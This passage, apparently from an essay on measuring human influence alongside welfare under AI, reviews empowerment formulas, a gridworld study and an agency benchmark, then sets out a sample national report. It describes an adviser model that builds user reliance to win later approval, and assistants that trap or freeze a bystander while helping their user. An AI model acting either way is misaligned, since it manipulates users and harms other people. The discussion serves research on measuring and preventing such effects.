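| Empowerment | Measures how strongly an agent's actions can affect future states | Does not show whether a person can still get what she wants |
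| Dominance order | Ranks one situation above another only if it allows everything the other does | Leaves many pairs unranked |

The dominance order resembles a cautious version of pairwise ranking. Oberman's example compares a person who is wealthy but housebound with one who is poor but mobile. Each can do things the other can't, so neither dominates, and ranking them requires a further judgement about what matters. When one person can do everything the other can and more, all sensible scores rank that person higher. For the same reason, the choice of aggregation rule matters little in a country where welfare and influence rise together.

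Oberman measures a person's power by the result she can guarantee whatever the AI says. Suppose a woman chooses every day between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, she always chooses the hard task. She now follows an AI adviser without thinking on 40% of days. If the adviser began to recommend the easy task, she would still choose the hard one on the other 60% of days, so she can guarantee an average of 0.60.

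If the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task, she gets 1 a day as before. Oberman's index of total loss has three parts:

loss = damage already done + guarantee lost − credit for a helpful adviser

In this case the index gives a loss of 0 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, although the woman could not fully protect herself if the adviser changed. Oberman points this out, and his framework records the fall in her guarantee separately. The example has the same structure as an index in which welfare offsets influence, because the good results she gets now cancel her loss of control over later ones.

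A user's reliance on an adviser can also grow after someone has checked it. In Oberman's model, the adviser receives approval from its user, and a user who relies on it more gives more approval. With one set of numbers, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.100. Sending it in the first round raises later approval by 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is a net loss, and by 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is a net gain. An inspector who measured reliance only at the start would find none in either case. This is a reason for an index to measure reliance repeatedly and report the trend.

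In this deliberately simple model, a person either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway. The model leaves out people who use the advice to form a better plan of their own, skills that fade with disuse, and the possibility that an AI changes what people want. Including fading skills would make the measured loss larger, while including people who learn from advice could make it smaller.

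### Adding up goals and people

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a measure of power for a whole population in four stages. It combines a person's ability to reach different goals into her individual power, then combines power across people, then across points in time, and finally across the different ways the future could go. A loss of influence can be hidden at any of these stages.

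Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give formulas for a similar procedure. They want AI systems to increase human power, so their metric is a target for AI and not only a statistic. For each possible goal, let V be the probability that a person achieves it if she tries. Then:

X = V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + … + Vₙ^ζ

power = log₂ X

The suggested value of ζ is 2, which favours reliable choices. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2 and a power of 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has an X of 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and a power of 0 bits.

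The formula accounts for what people know and how well they can plan. This helps answer an objection in the LessWrong post, that a remote control for the universe gives you little power if you don't know what the buttons do. But the formula treats all goals alike. If a woman loses the ability to vote out her government or join a union and gains two new kinds of holiday, her X stays the same. Heitzig and Potham treat goals equally because they don't want the AI to guess what people care about. But someone building an index of influence would have to decide which goals count.

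To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those with little power:

score = −(X₁^(−ξ) + X₂^(−ξ) + …)^η

The exponent η affects how the AI trades power between periods, but not which of two situations scores higher at one moment. With ξ set to 1, one of the suggested values, the formula ranks situations in the same order as the harmonic mean of X. Suppose ten people each have an X of 4 and one of them loses power. The table shows the X each of the other nine would need to keep the score unchanged.

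| One person's X falls to | X the other nine need |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.4 | none is enough |

An X of 0.5 describes someone who faces a coin toss she can't affect. In a group of ten, the formula strongly protects the last of a person's power, as Heitzig and Potham intend. But in a population of a million, one person's fall from 4 to 0.5 would be offset if everyone else's X rose from 4 to 4.00003. Adding people weakens the protection, as adding dimensions did in the break-even examples. A publisher who uses this formula should also report how many people have an X of 1 or less.

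Combining years raises the same problem. Heitzig and Potham discount later periods, though they also penalise uneven power over time. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, a loss that starts in 30 years counts about a fifth as much as the same loss starting today, which is a low weight for a loss that may be permanent.

### When helping one person costs another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens when an AI increases one person's power and ignores everyone else's. They simulated 5 × 5 grids, each with a user, a bystander, an AI assistant, and boxes that can block the way. The user and bystander were computer programs that tried to reach goals on the grid. The team measured an agent's empowerment by how much its moves affected where it would be three steps later.

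They trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with each trained assistant to its empowerment with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
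|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had a reason to harm the bystander. In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped because opening the way wouldn't help the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant already expected random movements, so it had less reason to stop them.

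The rates depend on what the assistant is compared with. A random assistant with the power to freeze would presumably sometimes freeze the bystander too, so it is an easy standard to beat in the last row. The program that generated the layouts also started the user in a tight spot surrounded by boxes. The experiment shows that the problem can arise without bad intentions, but not how common it would be in an office or a city.

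The result most relevant to an index comes from Yang and colleagues' preliminary test of adding the two empowerment scores together. In 106 of 110 new layouts, the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. An assistant trained on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. As a result, the user achieved fewer goals and the bystander achieved more.

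A sum with equal weights makes an assistant consider the bystander, but one person's gain can still fully offset another's loss. Suppose the user and the bystander each have 1.0 bit of power. If the user's power rises to 1.5 and the bystander's falls to 0.6, the sum rises from 2.0 to 2.1. Heitzig and Potham's formula, with ξ set to 1, scores the new situation slightly lower than the old one. Neither score shows that the bystander lost 40% of her power, so the publisher still needs to report individual losses.

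### A benchmark whose average hides an opposite result

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants behave in ways that support human agency. Its designers used language models to generate and check simulated user questions and to grade the assistants' answers on six kinds of behaviour. They found low to moderate support for human agency, which varied widely across companies and behaviours.

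Anthropic's models gave the most support overall, but the least on the behaviour the benchmark calls "Avoid Value Manipulation". A buyer worried about manipulation who went by the overall score would therefore have chosen the company whose models did worst on that behaviour. The overall score masked this weakness even though it measured only influence, not welfare.

Small leads on several behaviours can outweigh a much larger deficit on another. With six equally weighted behaviours, an assistant that is 0.05 ahead on five of them can be almost 0.25 behind on the sixth and still have the higher average. Pairwise comparison would also favour it, by five to one. A minimum score would reflect the weakness only if the sixth behaviour was also the assistant's lowest score.

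The benchmark measures how assistants behave in simulated conversations, which is different from measuring people's influence over governments and firms. The graders were also language models, so they could miss the same problems as the systems they graded. Still, the separate scores are more useful than their average, because neither greater capability nor training to follow instructions consistently came with better support. A publisher therefore can't assume that the next model will improve on all six scores.

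### A sample report for an imaginary country

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but notes that neither has an agreed scale. A report on influence therefore has to define its units. The example below uses an invented country and invented figures. Each of the four components of influence is a share from 0 to 1, so zero has a clear meaning, and the influence score is their arithmetic mean.

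| | Ten years ago | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Welfare score** | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Influence score** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Major government decisions that needed human agreement, including on the list of options | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Major company decisions that needed human agreement, including on the list of options | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Planted AI errors that human reviewers caught | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
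| Essential services that passed a drill without AI | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

*Weakest component:* planted errors caught, at 0.36.

*Trend:* influence has fallen by 0.13 in ten years and by 0.03 in the past year.

An independent office issues an alert if the influence score has fallen by more than 0.05 over the past ten years, or if any component has fallen by more than 0.10. The government must then explain the fall in parliament. The starting year stays fixed in later reports.

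*Status:* alert, for the influence score and for every component except government decisions.

The report should also state how precise the figures are. If the office planted 400 errors each year, the ten-year fall from 0.60 to 0.36 is far too large to be due to chance, but the latest fall, from 0.42 to 0.36, could be.

A supporter of full offsetting would add a joint score at the top. The equally weighted arithmetic mean of welfare and influence is 0.705, up from 0.70 ten years ago, so the headline score would show a slight improvement.

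If the index allowed partial offsetting, the joint score would be the geometric mean, which has fallen from 0.70 in the starting year to 0.69 now. Last year it was 0.71, even though the influence score had already dropped by 0.10, so the joint score would have shown no decline from the starting year until now.

Pairwise ranking would compare this year with ten years ago, and the two would tie if welfare had half the weight and the four components shared the other half. A veto threshold of 0.20 would rule out the claim that this year is at least as good, because the share of planted errors caught has fallen by 0.24.

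Someone who favours minimum scores would report 0.36 as the headline figure. With a floor of 0.40 for each component, the country would have met the standard last year and failed it this year. Supporters of counting would also want a line showing how many people have no say at work or in government, since none of the four components measures how influence is spread across the population.

A supporter of separate reporting would make the fewest changes, but might remove the influence score of 0.57 because it averages a 0.05 fall in one component with a 0.24 fall in another.
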